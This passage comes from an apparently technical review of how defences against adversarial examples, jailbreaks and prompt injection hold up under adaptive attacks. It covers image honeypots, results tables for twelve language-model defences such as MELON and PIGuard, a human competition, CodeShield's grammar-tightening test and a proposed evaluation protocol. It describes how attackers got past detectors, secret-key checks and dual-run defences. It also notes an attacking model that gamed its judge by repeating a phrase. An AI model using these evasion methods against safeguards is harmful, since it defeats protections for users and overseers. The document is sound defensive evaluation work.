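Another of the 13 defences blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it. Its developers' adaptive attack reduced accuracy to about 57%, only slightly lower than the 63% left by an attack that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues treat such a small difference as a warning sign, since knowing about a defence should almost always help an attacker substantially. When they took the blending into account at every step of the attack, accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same classifier without the defence.

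### A honeypot for attackers

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, also called their defence a honeypot, but theirs is a trap for the attacker's search, whereas CodeShield's is code that replaces a harmful answer. They train an image classifier to make a predictable mistake whenever a certain small pattern appears. An attacker searching for ways to fool the classifier tends to find this easily exploited weakness, and the resulting images leave a recognisable trace in the classifier's internal states.

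The defence measures the trace by cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(x) = \frac{h(x) \cdot S}{\lVert h(x) \rVert \, \lVert S \rVert}$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of internal values for image *x*, and *S* is the trap's signature, the average of these lists over images that contain the pattern. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image. With traps for every class, the system rejected at least 94% of the images from each of six standard attacks and 5% of ordinary images.

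Nicholas Carlini offered to test the honeypots defence after a leading security conference accepted the paper describing it. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, reports that the basic version failed within two and a half hours of his first look at the code. The measure was the chance that the detector rates a random attack image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the detector had scored at least 0.97 against earlier attacks.

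Carlini first altered images using a formula that rewards fooling the classifier and penalises resemblance to the signature. This cut the score to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain why. In a second attack, Carlini worked on one goal at a time, turning to evading the detector only when the image already fooled the classifier. This cut the score to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the attacks at a threshold that rejected 10% of ordinary images.

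Keeping the signature secret did not help. The trap pulls ordinary attacks towards the same place, so an attacker can estimate *S* by running many of them and averaging the results. An attacker might similarly learn to recognise CodeShield's honeypot code, since anyone can collect a few hundred examples and look for what they have in common.

Shan and colleagues then partly countered the break by changing the defence to check a random 5% of the internal values each time. In their own tests on handwritten digits, this cut the success rate of an attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90% to about 40%. They still wrote that the defence had significant vulnerabilities and needed more work.

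A year later, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked the defence, including this randomisation, in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Shan and colleagues had reported a 2% success rate for attacks. The new attack had a 100% success rate with equally small changes to the images, even when the detector was allowed to reject 5% of ordinary images. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the images evaded their detector.

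Bryniarski and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to attacks that wasted the small changes an attacker may make to an image. A poor attack uses them to do far more than is needed to evade the detector, while the classifier still labels the image correctly.

### Twelve language-model defences

Nasr and colleagues say that language model researchers have mostly ignored these lessons. In their October 2025 paper, they judged adaptive testing of language models to be worse than image researchers' testing had been a decade earlier. The paper is now on the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a leading conference.

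Some of the 12 defences the researchers tested are meant to stop jailbreaks, but most are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model reads while working for someone else. The researchers used four families of attack. The first uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. The second trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning. The third has a language model repeatedly revise the most promising attempts, and the fourth uses human attackers. All four involve proposing an attack, scoring the result and using the score to choose what to try next.

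The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with injected instructions. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the automated search. The last column includes only cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Median tries to first success |
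|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON (secret prompt) | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

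PIGuard and MELON stopped the fixed attack completely, but the adaptive search still succeeded in most cases. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, whereas the search succeeded 75% of the time. On that model, even a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly if tested against the fixed attack alone.

The four detectors are separate models that flag suspicious text. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it Gemini completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%, so some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from blocking too much. The attacker also had an advantage in the test because it could see each detector's confidence score. A hosted service can hide that score, but people with less information also got past the detectors.

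Two defences depend on a secret, which Kerckhoffs warned against. Data Sentinel hides a key in an instruction and asks a model to repeat the key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system treats the text as an attack. The reinforcement-learning attack passed this check and still made the main model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

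MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a hidden dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions both times, they probably came from injected instructions. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacking model had no information about the defence. Once the attacking model had the MELON paper, it quickly found text that affected only one of the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%.

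Training on known attacks did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, from a reported 2% to 96%. Circuit Breakers, which did well against a prompt attack in the CCS paper, failed on every HarmBench request.

### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They compared people directly with the automated search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios within 800 tries, while for each scenario at least one person succeeded.

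This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Running the search several times would probably have narrowed the gap. The 100% figure is still the relevant one for a public service, which has to withstand every attacker.

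The competition's results also depend heavily on the choice of measure. At most 2.4% of submissions succeeded against each of the six models protected by MELON, but participants still found 69 working attacks, any of which a real attacker could reuse. Success rates per submission also depend on who is attacking and how hard they try. For one Gemini model, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard on and 9.3% with it off, although the detector is very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack.

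### Follow-ups

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. That is less true now that language models can do some of the analysis. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code read a defence's source code, worked out its hidden assumptions and wrote attacks to match. They raised success rates by up to 50–60% against three defences, including Data Sentinel and MELON. A small research team can therefore run a much better test than it could in 2020.

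*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that learned from a model's replies over hundreds of rounds. The researchers hid secrets in the model's instructions and tested nine set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only an output filter written in ordinary program code held, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks. As in the Purple Problem, the filter only had to recognise known text.

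Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested a defence of this external kind, Progent, in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Progent checks each action an agent tries to take against fixed rules, regardless of what the model has read. On a small Qwen model, it cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and a handmade adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. By Tramèr and colleagues' reasoning, an adaptive attack that does worse than a standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues call their result one small data point.

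Some developers now plan for adaptive attackers from the start. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests its defence against six adaptive attacks, though on only 40 cases. Even if the defence stopped every attack in a test that small, the true attack success rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive testing a prerequisite for any credible safety claim.

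### CodeShield's adaptive test

Zhang, Lu and Li ran an adaptive test, which many developers of defences still don't do. Their attacker knows that CodeShield produces honeypot code. For each malicious request, a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reads the latest answer and rewrites the grammar to exclude the harmless code in it. The trained model then answers again under the tighter grammar, and the process repeats for up to ten rounds. The table compares the results, in per cent, with those under an ordinary Python grammar.

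| Model | Collection | Attack success: ordinary grammar | Attack success: after tightening | Malicious rate: ordinary grammar | Malicious rate: after tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | RMCBench | 7.7 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| | MalwareBench | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMCBench | 7.9 | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| | MalwareBench | 3.3 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | RMCBench | 6.0 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
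| | MalwareBench | 9.7 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The final attack success rates were between 4% and 13%, far below those of the original models under an ordinary grammar, so most of the protection remained.

Attack success rose by more than half in three of the six rows, so Zhang, Lu and Li are too generous in concluding that the rates show "little increase". For Qwen2.5-7B on MalwareBench, it rose from about 11 requests in 320 to about 28. But the average malicious rate over the six rows stayed at 2.7%, so the attacker got more harmful output but, on average, no more code that did what the request asked. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B on RMCBench, where the malicious rate more than doubled.

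Attack success fell in two rows. Apart from random variation, this should not happen with a competent attacker, who can go back to the ordinary grammar if tightening it makes the attack less successful. The likely explanation is the wasted effort that Bryniarski and colleagues describe, because the attacking model was asked only to exclude harmless code. A better attacker would also make sure that the grammar still allowed malicious programs.

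### Counting only the last round

Zhang, Lu and Li scored only the answer from the final round, so their rates exclude attacks that succeeded only in an earlier round. Tramèr and colleagues corrected the same mistake in the test of error-correcting codes. Nasr and colleagues avoided it by giving their reinforcement-learning attacker five rounds per session and scoring the best one.

If an attacker succeeds 5% of the time in each round, ten independent rounds would produce at least one success for about 40% of requests. Real rounds are not independent, since each grammar builds on the one before and ten failures may have the same cause. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, in coding tasks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Assuming independent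 attempts would have predicted 38% for ten, which is close to the measured rate, but 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

CodeShield's rate over all ten rounds may be closer to 10% or to 40%. For Qwen2.5-7B on MalwareBench, it is at least 8.6%, the rate in the final round. If the researchers kept the answers from earlier rounds, they could calculate the overall rate by running the judge on them, without any new attacks.

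### How far the judge can be trusted

The judge model agreed with the researchers on 87% of a sample of only 100 responses, so the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. Errors of this size matter a great deal when measuring a rise from 3.3% to 8.6%.

At such low rates, the main danger is harm that the judge misses. A judge that flags 3.3% of outputs can have raised false alarms on at most 3.3%, but it could have missed harm in any of the other 96.7%. If it missed harm in one in twenty of those, the true rate would be

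$$3.3\% + 0.05 \times 96.7\% \approx 8.1\%$$

The judge's mistakes would then be almost as large as the effect of ten rounds of tightening. If the judge makes the same mistakes under both grammars, the comparison still holds. But tightened grammars produce stranger code, which may be harder to judge.

People could check this without much work by labelling every output the judge flagged, which is fewer than 30 per run in the case above, and a random sample of the rest. They should check each grammar separately, because an overall agreement rate wouldn't show which grammars the mistakes are in.

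### What the test left out

All three models have seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. A larger model might learn the preference for honeypot code more thoroughly, but it might also write working malware under grammars so restrictive that a small model produces nonsense. The test does not show which effect would be stronger.

The tests also used only one kind of attacker, which rewrote the grammar but never the request, although Zhang, Lu and Li's threat model allows both. In the CCS tests of Circuit Breakers, combining a prompt attack with a forced schema worked far better than using either alone. Nobody has reported a similar combination against CodeShield. The attacker also saw only the model's answers, while someone who has downloaded the weights can read the probability of every token. No human attackers took part.

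### A test protocol

In a better test, the evaluators first state what the attacker is allowed to do. For output constraints, they specify the constraint language (option lists, regular expressions, JSON schemas or full grammars), any limit on the size of a constraint, and whether the attacker can force particular text in the output or see token probabilities. Tests with JSON schemas don't show whether a defence would withstand full grammars. The attackers should also get the defence's paper and code.

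The researchers should then check that their attack works at all. Tramèr and colleagues became suspicious of a speech-recognition defence because an attack that could distort the audio without limit still sometimes failed. Here, the researchers can run a similar check with a series of grammars that force more and more of a harmful program, up to the whole text. The success rate should rise to 100%, and if it doesn't, the attack software has a fault.

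The test should include at least five attackers: a plain request without a constraint, the same request with an ordinary grammar, a model that tightens the grammar, a grammar that forces the opening lines, and a prompt attack combined with a grammar. People should also attack the defence, with prizes if the budget allows. Even without a competition, the developers can spend a few days attacking it themselves, since they know best where it is weak. A request counts as broken if any attacker succeeds in any round.

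For an attack to count as successful, the harmful output also has to work. A judge model that only reads code may accept a program that crashes, and an automated attacker will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the attacking model earned high scores just by repeating a phrase many times, so the researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand. Researchers testing malicious code would need to run the programs on an isolated machine and record separately how many are harmful and how many do what was requested.

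Evaluators should report success rates at several levels of attacker effort, for example after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries per request, because a single figure can hide a sudden change. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack had almost no success for much of its training, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked. Stopping the test early would have made the defence look nearly perfect. If the success rate is still rising when the test ends, the final figure is only a lower limit.

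Finally, the test should measure how much the defence interferes with honest callers' work. PIGuard's results would look respectable if the column for ordinary tasks were left out. For CodeShield, the most informative cases would be legitimate security tasks and honest requests with unusually narrow grammars. These measurements have to use the same model version and settings as the attack test, because a developer can make almost any defence look safe by making it stricter for that test alone.
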